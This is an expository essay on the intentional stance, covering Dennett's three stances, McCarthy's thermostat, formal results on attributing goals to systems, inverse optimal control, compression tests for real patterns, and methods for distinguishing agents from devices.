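# Why descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals fit designed and evolved systems

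## What it means to describe a system by its beliefs and goals

An intentional description explains what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it, as in "She took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry." In philosophy, "intentional" means "about something", as a belief can be about the rain, rather than "on purpose". People describe each other this way all the time, and they also describe dogs, companies, chess programs and central heating this way. Much of the subject concerns what these descriptions achieve when applied to things other than people, and why they work there as often as they do.

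The standard example is a chess-playing computer, which Dennett (1971) used in *Intentional Systems* to distinguish three ways of predicting the same machine. An opponent who wants to predict the computer's next move could measure the electrical state of every component and use the laws of physics to calculate which move it will print. This is the physical stance, which means predicting a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Doing this for a working computer is possible in principle but would take an absurd amount of work, and people mostly use the physical stance when something has broken. Someone who knows nothing about programming can still use it to predict that an unplugged computer will not respond.

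The design stance predicts what a system will do by assuming that it works as designed. Someone playing against a computer can take this stance if he can get hold of its program, because he can then work through the instructions by hand and ignore what the machine's parts are made of. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. People look at the setting and expect the clock to ring then, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

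He can also ignore the program and ask what the machine's best move would be, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information it has. This is the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with the beliefs and goals it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. An intentional system is any system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict this way. Dennett reported that by 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, and that an opponent's best hope was to work out the machine's best move and expect it to make that move.

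Predicting the computer's moves from the intentional stance is riskier than predicting them from its program. Both kinds of prediction fail if the machine breaks down, but predictions from the intentional stance also depend on the design being good, so they fail if the machine is a poor player. The opponent usually ends up with a short list of likely moves. A typical position offers very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so narrowing the options that far is a real predictive success even when nobody can name the exact move. The opponent can also change stance whenever he likes. If he later takes a job repairing the same computer, he will want to know its voltages, even though the computer hasn't changed.

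### How to attribute beliefs and goals

In *True Believers* Dennett turned the intentional stance into something close to a recipe:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. The working rule is to credit it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has put within reach.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people the list starts with survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain, procreation and entertainment. It then grows to take in whatever the person believes to be the best means to those.
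4. Predict that it will do what furthers those goals in the light of those beliefs.

"Ought" here refers to good design, not morality. The observer works out what a well-made system in that position would believe, without opening it up to look for beliefs. He can still attribute false beliefs and strange desires, but each needs an explanation (somebody lied to the person, the light was bad), and the explanation itself consists mostly of true beliefs. He also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises this downward as evidence comes in. In practice people revise it last. When a prediction about someone fails, they suppose that he did not hear, or that he cares more about something else, before they suppose that he is irrational. This is sensible with people but a little dangerous, because an observer can keep any attribution if he may adjust beliefs and goals without limit.

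To apply the recipe to a person, suppose somebody overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The listener assumes the caller believes that dinner needs wine and wants the evening to go well, and predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The listener can predict this without knowing anything about the route or the traffic. A physicist working from the particles would have to calculate all of it, including each time the car slows down and so avoids a collision.

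The list of beliefs and goals for a clam is much shorter. The observer assumes that the clam believes danger is near and wants to stay alive, and predicts that it will keep its shell shut until it has evidence that the danger has passed.

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist McCarthy (1979), gives the most careful account of what a thermostat believes and wants. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He allowed it only three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no belief even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy conceded that anyone can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. Doing so helps modestly, and mainly when one considers thermostats as a class, because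 the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary more than the three beliefs do. It was more useful when his own heating made the upstairs rooms too hot. He asked whether one thermostat wrongly "believed" that the rooms were cold or another wrongly "believed" that the water was. Neither did. A controller had "tried" to shut off the water, but a stuck valve had prevented it.

### Beliefs and goals as numbers

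Decision theorists make the same ideas precise, starting from the behaviour to be explained. A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of inputs. The clam's policy covers every sequence of shadows and vibrations that could reach it, including those that never will, so nobody observes the whole policy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) assume that the theorist knows the policy or has a model of it. This is a larger assumption for a clam than for a program that anybody can rerun.

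A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers more strongly. Give the clam 10 for an undisturbed meal, −100 for being eaten and 0 for staying shut (the numbers are invented). The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If there is a 10% chance that a predator is waiting, then opening the shell has an expected utility of

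0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

Staying shut scores 0, so a clam that maximises expected utility stays shut.

The clam's 10% probability of a predator depends partly on its prior, the set of probabilities that an agent gives to possible states of the world before new evidence arrives. Suppose the clam's prior for a predator is 1 in 100, and a passing shadow is eleven times as likely when a predator is near as when none is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds of a predator by eleven. This raises them from 1:99 to 11:99, which is a probability of 10%. Before the shadow, opening had an expected utility of 8.9, so the clam would have opened.

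No clam does this arithmetic, and an observer can't reverse it to work out the beliefs and goals from the behaviour. A clam that puts the chance of a predator at 50% and rates being eaten at only −20 also stays shut after the shadow, so an observer couldn't tell the two clams apart from that one action. Dennett accepted in 1971 that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other in a circle. He thought only the creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption of good design could anchor them.

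An as-if agent is a system that behaves as a rational agent with certain beliefs and goals would, whatever is inside it. McGregor and colleagues define as-if agents relative to a theory of rationality and a set of beliefs and goals to put into it. They leave open whether a "true" agent must meet some further condition. Researchers have long disagreed about that, often using thermostats as an example, but someone who doubts that a thermostat is a true agent can still want a theory of the sense in which it behaves like one. McGregor and colleagues use a simpler theory of rationality than expected utility. The agent acts to maximise the probability that a single goal event happens at least once, which amounts to a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its beliefs are represented by an environment that the system acts as though it were in, which need not resemble the real one. For example,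 a clam that shuts when a boat passes over acts as though boats' shadows belonged to predators.

### Origins

This literature dealt with goals before it dealt with beliefs. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. Their essay grew out of war work in which, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next.

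Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at some final condition, and they said that not all machines qualify. A roulette wheel is designed to have no such condition. A clock serves somebody's purpose, but its movement doesn't tend towards any particular state. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target does have a goal, which is part of how the torpedo itself works. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague but kept the concept because they found it useful.

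Their scheme contains almost nothing that corresponds to belief. Dennett added belief in 1971, along with the assumption of rationality that links beliefs and goals to actions. McCarthy, who wanted to design intelligent programs, described his views as very similar to Dennett's, but he asked more narrowly which mental terms apply to which machines. He called an attribution legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. By this standard, the thermostat's three beliefs are legitimate but barely useful. His better example is a time-sharing system, a large program that divides one computer among many users. When it refuses to run a user's job, a technician can ask whether it "believes" that the user's quota has run out, and can often test the idea without knowing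 much about the code.

### Fit, cause and reality

Arguments about whether thermostats have beliefs tend to mix separate questions. One is whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals fits a system's behaviour. Dennett judges this by how well the description predicts that behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether the system's physical dynamics are consistent with reading it as a rational agent that holds beliefs and acts optimally on them. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choosing actions without seeing the full state of the world.) A description can pass this consistency test and still be useless, for example, that a lectern "wants" to stay where it is.

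Being able to predict a system by its beliefs and goals doesn't explain why that description fits. If astrology did predict what some people do, anyone could learn the method from astrologers and still have no idea why it worked on those people. Dennett's short answer for thermostats and human beings is that engineers designed thermostats and evolution designed human beings. Whether the beliefs and goals are real is a further question. Dennett set it aside in 1971 on the grounds that it made no difference to the predictions. Ten years later, he argued that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

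A description in terms of goals can be useful even when hardly anyone would conclude that the thing described has desires. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes takes a second-best path by mistake, so you can protect a water pump by making another, better path more obvious. The description fits well enough to save a pump, but nobody designed lightning and selection didn't shape it, so the fit must have some other cause.

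### The observer's limits and the system's

Some limits on time, memory and computation belong to the observer, and they explain why a short description is useful. McCarthy considered a program whose complete listing is available, so that anyone could in principle predict its behaviour by simulating it and its surroundings. He still saw reasons to talk about its beliefs. The listing does not show the program's current state. The simulation may be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations may establish the general statement someone wants. A programmer can also often diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking for the code that produced it. McCarthy recognised that all these reasons concern the limits of the person describing the program. Most of them would disappear if that person had unlimited computing power, even though the program would behave exactly as before.

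Other limits belong to the system itself, and removing one would change how the system behaves, whoever is watching. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas a bloodhound just follows the trail. Rosenblueth and colleagues put this down to the senses, since a dog can judge distance by smell but cannot use it to extrapolate a path. Internal organisation also sets limits. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone, and they thought it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage predictions much more complex than that. The chess programs of the 1970s had a comparable weakness. McCarthy thought they had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and that this explained many of their failings.

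A person playing against a chess program has to deal with both his own limits and the program's. He cannot run the program in his head, so he predicts that it will play the best move. But if the program looks only four moves ahead, it may fall into a trap that closes on the sixth, and he will predict it better by attributing to it the goal of winning and a horizon of four moves. Allowing for such limits complicates the theory. McGregor and colleagues show that when a system has no such limits, an observer who has attributed a belief to it can always attribute an updated belief after each new observation, using a variant of Bayes' rule. When the system's memory is limited, this can fail, and the only optimal policy may be partly random.

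## When a goal description is informative and when it is empty

Successfully predicting something's behaviour from beliefs and desires is not enough to make it an intentional system, because then everything would be one. Dennett's example is a lectern. He supposes that it is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does.

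Dennett disqualified the lectern because saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there gives nobody new predictive power. The audience already knew the lectern would stay put, and he had chosen the belief and the desire to fit. A chess program's opponent, by contrast, doesn't know its next move and uses the goal of checkmate to predict it. Dennett's reason seems right, but it makes the fault depend on what the audience happened to know. Somebody who had never seen furniture would learn something true from hearing that the lectern wants to stay put. He would learn just as much from hearing that it stays put, so a better test is whether the goal adds anything to a plain description of the behaviour. If someone pushes the lectern two metres to the left, it stays there too, and to save his description Dennett would have to say that the lectern now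 believes the centre of the civilised world is two metres further left.

In decision theory, any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances can be described as maximising utility perfectly, using a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. A man who walks into a lamp post maximises such a function, and if he had walked round it, he would have maximised a different one. Writing down the function requires already knowing the behaviour, so the function can't be used to predict it.

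### Every system fits some goal and some beliefs

To work out how widely goals can be attributed to systems, McGregor and colleagues treat a system and its environment as two machines that exchange signals in discrete steps. The system receives sensor values from the environment and sends back actions. The environment also produces a second signal, which the system cannot observe, indicating whether success has occurred. They call an environment with a success signal a teleo-environment. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to bring about success at least once. If a system's policy is optimal in this sense, a theorist may attribute that environment and its goal to the system.

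Every policy is optimal for at least one teleo-environment. If success comes at the first step whatever the system does, every policy does equally well and is therefore optimal, including the policies of a lectern and a pair of dice. Describing a system as optimal for such a teleo-environment is consistent, but the description can't be used to predict what the system will do.

A stricter requirement is that the policy be *uniquely* optimal, so that anyone who knows the attributed beliefs and goal can work out the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show that the policies meeting this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always give the same action after the same history.

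A random policy can't be the only optimal policy for a goal. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for going left and for going right, and an average can't be higher than both numbers. So if tossing the coin is optimal, always going left and always going right are also optimal.

For any deterministic policy, a theorist can construct an environment in which a system's first departure from the policy rules out any later success. One way is to have the environment send sensor values at random, so that every history can occur, and grant success with probability 1/2 at each step as long as every action so far has been the prescribed one. A system that never departs from the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that first departs at its tenth action has had nine chances, so it succeeds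 with probability 1 − (1/2)⁹, or about 0.998. Any departure makes the probability of success less than 1, so the prescribed policy is the only optimal one.

This method assigns a goal to the clock that Rosenblueth and colleagues refused to call purposeful. It describes the clock as "believing" that a single wrong tick would ruin everything and "wanting" to avoid ruin.

McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem "in a sense". Someone might have hoped that agents, being optimal for something, would show special features in their behaviour by which an observer could pick them out. Among deterministic systems there is nothing to pick out, because every one of them is optimal for something. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give the proofs and question whether anybody can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents this way. (The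 theorem assumes no limits, such as a limited memory, on the policies a system can follow.)

The framework determines which attributions are consistent but does not rank them, so the theorem doesn't show that all goal descriptions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues list a ranking as a crucial missing component, since Dennett's idea was that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that it is not very useful to describe a real agent as believing that it must act exactly as it does or fail, and that the remedy lies in bounded rationality, on which they have only made a start. The framework also omits the form in which an agent holds a belief. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, though both beliefs concern the same state of the jar. The framework can't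 distinguish these beliefs, so it can't account for a person who gives the number immediately but gets its square wrong.

This framework also gives the theorist more freedom than classical representation theorems do. Theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's start from an agent's preferences and recover a utility function that is unique apart from simple transformations such as a change of scale. In this framework, completely different teleo-environments can fit the same policy, partly because the theorist may change the environment along with the goal. An obvious way to make goal descriptions more informative is to hold the environment fixed and limit which goals are allowed.

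### Restricting the permitted goals

In control engineering, a control law is a rule that sets a machine's input based on its present state. Engineers usually start with a cost function and look for the law that minimises it. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question of which laws are optimal for some cost function of a given kind. This is called the inverse problem of optimal control.

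Let x be the tilt of a pole that a machine is trying to balance, and let u be the machine's push. Left alone, the tilt grows at a rate equal to its own size, and the push adds to that rate:

x′ = x + u.

Consider control laws of the form u = −kx, which push back in proportion to the tilt. The number k is the gain. Under such a law x′ = −(k − 1)x, so the tilt dies away if k is greater than 1. Now let the permitted goals be those that minimise the total over time of

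qx² + u², with q not negative.

The first term is the cost of tilt and the second is the cost of effort, and q sets how much tilt matters compared with effort. If the tilt starts at 1, a controller with gain k runs up a total cost of (q + k²) / (2(k − 1)). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k² − 2k − q = 0, and the solution that keeps the pole up is

k = 1 + √(1 + q).

A controller with gain 3 therefore fits the goal with q = 3. A controller with gain 1.5 also keeps the pole up, but to fit it the square root would have to equal 0.5, which makes q = −0.75. That goal would reward tilt, which the rules forbid. Every gain between 1 and 2 is ruled out in the same way, while each gain from 2 upwards fits exactly one value of q. Physically, this boundary means that a controller with a permitted goal shrinks the tilt at least as fast as the tilt would have grown if left alone.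 So the statement "this controller minimises a cost function of this kind" can be false, and an engineer can check it by measuring one number.

An engineer can also use the attributed goal to predict how the controller will behave in untested conditions. Suppose a new pole falls twice as fast, so that x′ = 2x + u. The same calculation now gives k = 2 + √(4 + q). A controller that still minimises the cost with q = 3 should raise its gain to about 4.65. If it keeps a gain of 3, the pole stays up, but no permitted goal fits any more because the lowest permitted gain is now 4. In that case, the goal described the controller only under the old conditions.

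All of this disappears if the cost may also contain a term in x times u. Gain 1.5 is then optimal for the cost

2.25x² + 3xu + u² = (u + 1.5x)²,

which is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise. This is the vacuous utility function in another notation, since it penalises the controller for anything other than what it does. The recipe works for every gain, even a gain of 0.5, which lets the pole fall over. With the faster pole, it predicts that the gain will stay the same, exactly as the bare control law does.

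Cross terms, which multiply an input by part of the state, are sometimes justified. The power a motor delivers is force times speed, so an engineer who pays for electricity has a good reason to include one. But the reason must come from somewhere other than the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. Restricting the allowed goals also doesn't always leave only one. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two different costs to yield the same optimal control law when the dynamics are fixed.

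### Goals as compressed descriptions

An engineer can often list the permitted goals in advance, but nobody has such a list for a clam. Without a list, an observer can allow any goal but penalize goals that take longer to describe. Dennett (1991) developed this idea in *Real Patterns*, using six computer-printed frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the rows together form five black squares. The program then added random errors to each frame, a few in some and so many in the last that nobody can see the squares.

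A sender can transmit any frame as a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. If only a few dots break the frame's pattern, describing the pattern and listing those dots takes far fewer bits. This saves nothing for the last frame, because the list of exceptions is too long. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

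Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 9.8 bits, so a sender who lists the wrong dots one at a time saves nothing over sending all 900 dots once more than about 90 of them, a tenth of the frame, are wrong. Yet Dennett rightly counts frames with 25% noise as showing the pattern, because wrong dots are still rarer than right ones, and a code that exploits this can send such a frame in about 730 bits.

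Sending a name for a frame, such as the letter F, instead of the frame itself doesn't shorten the message. Dennett pointed out that the names would have to cover every frame that could have come up, and that names for all possible 900-dot frames must be 900 bits long. The same objection applies to the vacuous utility function. "It wants to do whatever it does" sounds short only because the listener can look at the behaviour. For a listener who can't, somebody has to write out which action gets the 1 in each circumstance, and this takes as much space as a table of the behaviour itself.

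Dennett used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show how descriptions in terms of goals can apply to a grid of simple cells. Each cell is either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, and nothing is hidden, so anyone with enough patience can calculate the future without error. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid, and others absorb them. In principle, one could use such patterns to build a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. Dennett quotes an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a self-copying machine that contains such a computer. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across.

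Suppose such a machine is playing chess against itself. An observer can predict what comes next by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. If he knows which arrangements stand for which moves, he can instead work out White's best move in his head. He will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine mid-game. But he saves an enormous amount of work, even though he knows the physics perfectly.

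How many errors to accept in exchange for a simpler description depends on what the description is for. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a lot of noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but he works much harder for each prediction. Brown says that his pattern is more real, and Jones answers that he is getting just as rich. Suppose that both bet one pound at even odds and that Jones is right 75% of the time. Jones then gains 50p a bet on average and Brown gains 90p, so Jones earns at least as much if he can place at least nine bets in the time Brown takes to place five. A chess player faces a similar choice. He can predict quickly, as Jones does, by expecting his opponent to make the best move, or he can do the extra work, as Brown does, of studying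 that opponent's old games for weak spots.

### A worked example

A system on a ten-by-ten grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Its policy is a table that lists one of these five actions for each of the 100 cells. Specifying one action takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so the whole table takes about 232 bits.

Now suppose the system mostly heads for one particular cell. Naming the cell takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The reader also needs a planner to turn the target into actions. Assume the planner moves the system along a shortest route, picks the sideways step when a sideways step and a vertical step would both bring it closer, and keeps it in place once it arrives. The tie-breaking rule is necessary because in 81 of the 100 cells two steps are equally good, and the target alone doesn't determine which one the system takes.

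In some cells the system may do something other than what the goal implies, and the description has to list these exceptions. Each exception adds about 8.6 bits, 6.6 to name the cell and 2 to say which of the other four actions the system takes there. With ten exceptions the goal description is 93 bits long, well under half the length of the table. With 26 it is 231 bits, and with 27 it is 240, so beyond about 26 exceptions the goal description is no longer shorter than the table.

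As with the dots, a more efficient code raises this limit. If the description specifies the exceptional cells as a set instead of one by one, the goal still shortens the description with up to about 64 exceptions, even when the description must also state how many there are. A system that chose its actions at random would disagree with the planner in about 80 cells, so a goal that does no better than chance still doesn't shorten the description.

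These figures leave out the length of the planner. If writing it down took more than about 225 bits, which is only 28 characters of ordinary computer text, the goal description would be longer than the table even with no exceptions to list. For one system on one small grid, it probably is longer. But the planner doesn't get longer as the grid grows. On a grid of 10,000 cells, the table takes about 23,200 bits and the target only 13.3. One planner can also serve any number of systems with different targets, and people who attribute goals already have a planner, which they use on each other every day.

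### Objections to the compression test

The lectern is a problem here too, because a record of its position over a year repeats a single entry and compresses extremely well. "It wants to be where it is" is therefore easily more economical than the bit map. A fair test compares the goal description with the best description that mentions no goals. The philosophers of science James Ladyman and Don Ross included a comparison with rivals in their 2007 test for real patterns. McAllister (2026) reports in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that they require a real pattern to support predictions and to be more economical than the bit map, and that no other real pattern may allow the same predictions with less computation. The lectern's desire fails this last requirement because "it stays where it is" gives the same predictions with less computation. The cost function with the cross term fails it too, because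 the bare control law does the same.

Dennett treated a high-level model, such as one that mentions only chess moves, as a compressed version of what the system does in detail. Tyler Millhouse raises a more basic objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), where he argues that the practice of data science complicates this reading and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. The chess machine in the Game of Life shows why one might doubt the reading. Nobody could reconstruct trillions of cells from the prediction "rook takes queen", so the prediction isn't a compressed copy of the grid in the way that a pattern plus its exceptions is a copy of a frame.

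Dennett allowed for inexact copies that keep only what the observer cares about. An observer who cares about the moves can treat them as the data and ask how briefly a goal describes them. The worked example does the same, since its data are steps on a grid and don't include motors or muscles. But someone still has to specify which arrangement of cells counts as a rook, and a description of the moves doesn't include that information. According to the Santa Fe Institute's account of a later paper by Millhouse, he does not consider compressibility sufficient on its own. He would look at how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern, and he argues that a short program can do this when the system really has the pattern.

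It is useful to count the complexity of the interpretation too. With a long enough dictionary, anyone could translate the flickering of a candle into a grandmaster's game, but the dictionary would have to contain the game. For the chess machine, a single dictionary works for every game it will ever play. An observer can therefore add the complexity of the interpretation to the total, as with the complexity of the planner, and still use the test.

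McAllister rejects Ladyman and Ross's last condition because he thinks it leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, for no reason except convenience. He points out that any set of data is the sum of any pattern one likes and whatever remains after subtracting it, and that scientists regularly find several patterns in the same data. For example, measurements of sea height contain an ellipsoid from the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and smaller local differences from tides, winds and currents. Oceanographers take all of these patterns seriously, even though the ellipsoid is the simplest and fits the measurements least closely. The same objection would apply to allowing only one goal, because a cat walking to the kitchen may be hungry and also avoiding the dog.

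He argues against compression itself as a test of whether a pattern is real. Suppose a structure in the world causes one pattern in the data, and nothing causes a second, bogus pattern. How well each pattern compresses the data depends on everything else that affected the measurements. An experimenter could rearrange those other influences to produce new data that the bogus pattern compresses better, even though the structure still has its effect. He argues that prediction doesn't help either, because a pattern that "fails" on new data just fits them with more noise than before, and any limit on how much noise to accept is arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

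McAllister asks which patterns correspond to structures in the world, and his argument has less force against using compression to test whether a description is informative. The result of that test should depend on the noise. A robot that heads for its charger may have the same machinery in an empty room as in a crowd that keeps knocking it off course, but someone who knows about the charger will predict its path much better in the empty room. The example of the bogus pattern is also weaker than it looks. If the experimenter arranges influences that reliably make the data follow the pattern, then something causes it, and if the fit is a coincidence, the next batch of data is unlikely to fit. The limit of 26 exceptions is the point at which one description becomes longer than the other, not a number that somebody picked as tolerable.

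That limit depends on the code, as the move from 26 to 64 showed, so McAllister has a point about convention. But the shortest descriptions of the same behaviour in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for a long record of behaviour, though it can decide the result on a grid of 100 cells.

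Some critics invent perverse patterns that satisfy the bare definition of a pattern. Andersen (2024) replies in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that they misunderstand the definition, which was never meant to separate good examples from bad ones. One can answer McGregor and colleagues' theorem in the same way. The definition of optimality allows a clock to be described as dreading a wrong tick. An observer can accept this and still ignore the description, because he would have to know how the clock ticks before he could say which ticks it dreads.

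## Measuring how well goals explain behaviour

The grid example compared two descriptions of a system by their length. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns a similar comparison into a probability. An observer watches a system receive inputs and return outputs, and considers two explanations. The system may be a "device", which responds to its inputs by a rule, or an "agent", which picks the outputs that best serve a goal. Either may be noisy. The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half, works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and uses Bayes' rule to update the two probabilities.

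### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter steers a triangle through the grid, and the observer, who knows the map, considers four possible goals, one for each balloon. As an agent, the triangle would take a best step towards its balloon except for some unknown proportion of errors. As a device, it would react only to the cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its own last move. These inputs give 24 possible situations and, before any noise, about 280 trillion possible rules.

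Suppose the triangle is already moving right and continues for ten more steps through empty cells, and each step is the only best one towards the red balloon. Chance would produce these moves about once in a million times. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, an agent that wants the red balloon produces them with probability 1/11. Red is one of four goals, so the agent explanation as a whole gives the moves a probability of at least 1/44. The device explanation gives them a probability of 1/286, because it has to allow for every possible response to an empty cell. The odds are therefore at least 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. Each time a new kind of situation first comes up, the probability under the device explanation falls by a further factor of 4, so a varied route to a balloon favours agents, while repetitive behaviour favours devices.

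The table gives the results for five of their trajectories. The middle columns show the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves under each explanation, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Lower values mean better predictions.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | less than 1 in 100 million |
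| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 99.999% |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | practically 0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon outweighed the detours. The list of goals did not include avoiding walls, so the test doesn't show how well that goal would explain the wall-follower's behaviour compared with the rule "turn when facing a wall". In the random case, the 92% for a device means very little, because it only shows that the device explanation fits less badly than the goal explanation. Guessing each of the 100 moves at one in four gives a log loss of 138.6 nats, which is lower than for either explanation.

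A purely reactive system can still count as an agent. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can pick good moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple.

The answer also depends on how the observer counts complexity. If he counts only the length of the shortest program, the device explanation can never do much worse than the agent explanation, because a device's program may contain a planner and a goal. If he counts computing time for devices but ignores the time agents spend planning, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising the agent explanation to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background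 knowledge and biases.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, assumes that the observer knows all of a system's internal states and how inputs change them, whereas Orseau and colleagues do not look inside the system. The observer proposes a model of a world with a hidden state, along with a reward and a mapping that assigns probabilities about the hidden state to each internal state of the system. The observer then checks two things. When an input moves the system into a new internal state, the probabilities assigned to that state must be exactly those that Bayes' rule prescribes. The system's output must also always be the best action given the probabilities assigned to its current state.

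In the example, the machine's internal state is a single number m between 0 and 1. In the dictionary, m stands for the probability that the world is in the first of two conditions. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Sondik proved in 1978 that this policy is optimal for this problem.

Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. In the attributed world, this action leaves the first condition in place half the time, and turns the second condition into the first 40% of the time. The first condition therefore now has a probability of 0.45. Next the machine receives input 1, which has a probability of 0.9 in the first condition and 0.4 in the second. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first condition to

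(0.9 × 0.45) / (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.648.

The machine's own rule for this case replaces m with 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which also gives 0.648. If the input had been 2, both calculations would have given 0.12.

As with McGregor and colleagues' as-if agents, the attributed world need not resemble the real one, because the test doesn't take the machine's surroundings into account. Even a machine with no outputs can have consistent beliefs about a world that it supposedly influences. But the test is very strict about updating, which must be exactly Bayesian. A machine that only approximately follows Bayes' rule fails, so presumably every animal does too.

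### Changing what the actions do

A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as any plug. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the method of Orseau and colleagues may classify such a rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, its behaviour is too short to compress. They propose instead defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

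To apply this definition, the observer has to experiment. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse on the middle one of three squares, which can go left or right over ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and repeats the game until the mouse has had a chance to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its choice depends on where its actions lead.

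Further experiments separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, it should again reverse its choice. If whether the mouse gets cheese then no longer depends on where it ends up, a mouse that only wanted cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

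Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic series of such experiments correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and which agent each belongs to, given five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which a mouse is unlikely to do. Another fails when a person and a robot share a single goal, and the procedure then wrongly treats them as one agent.

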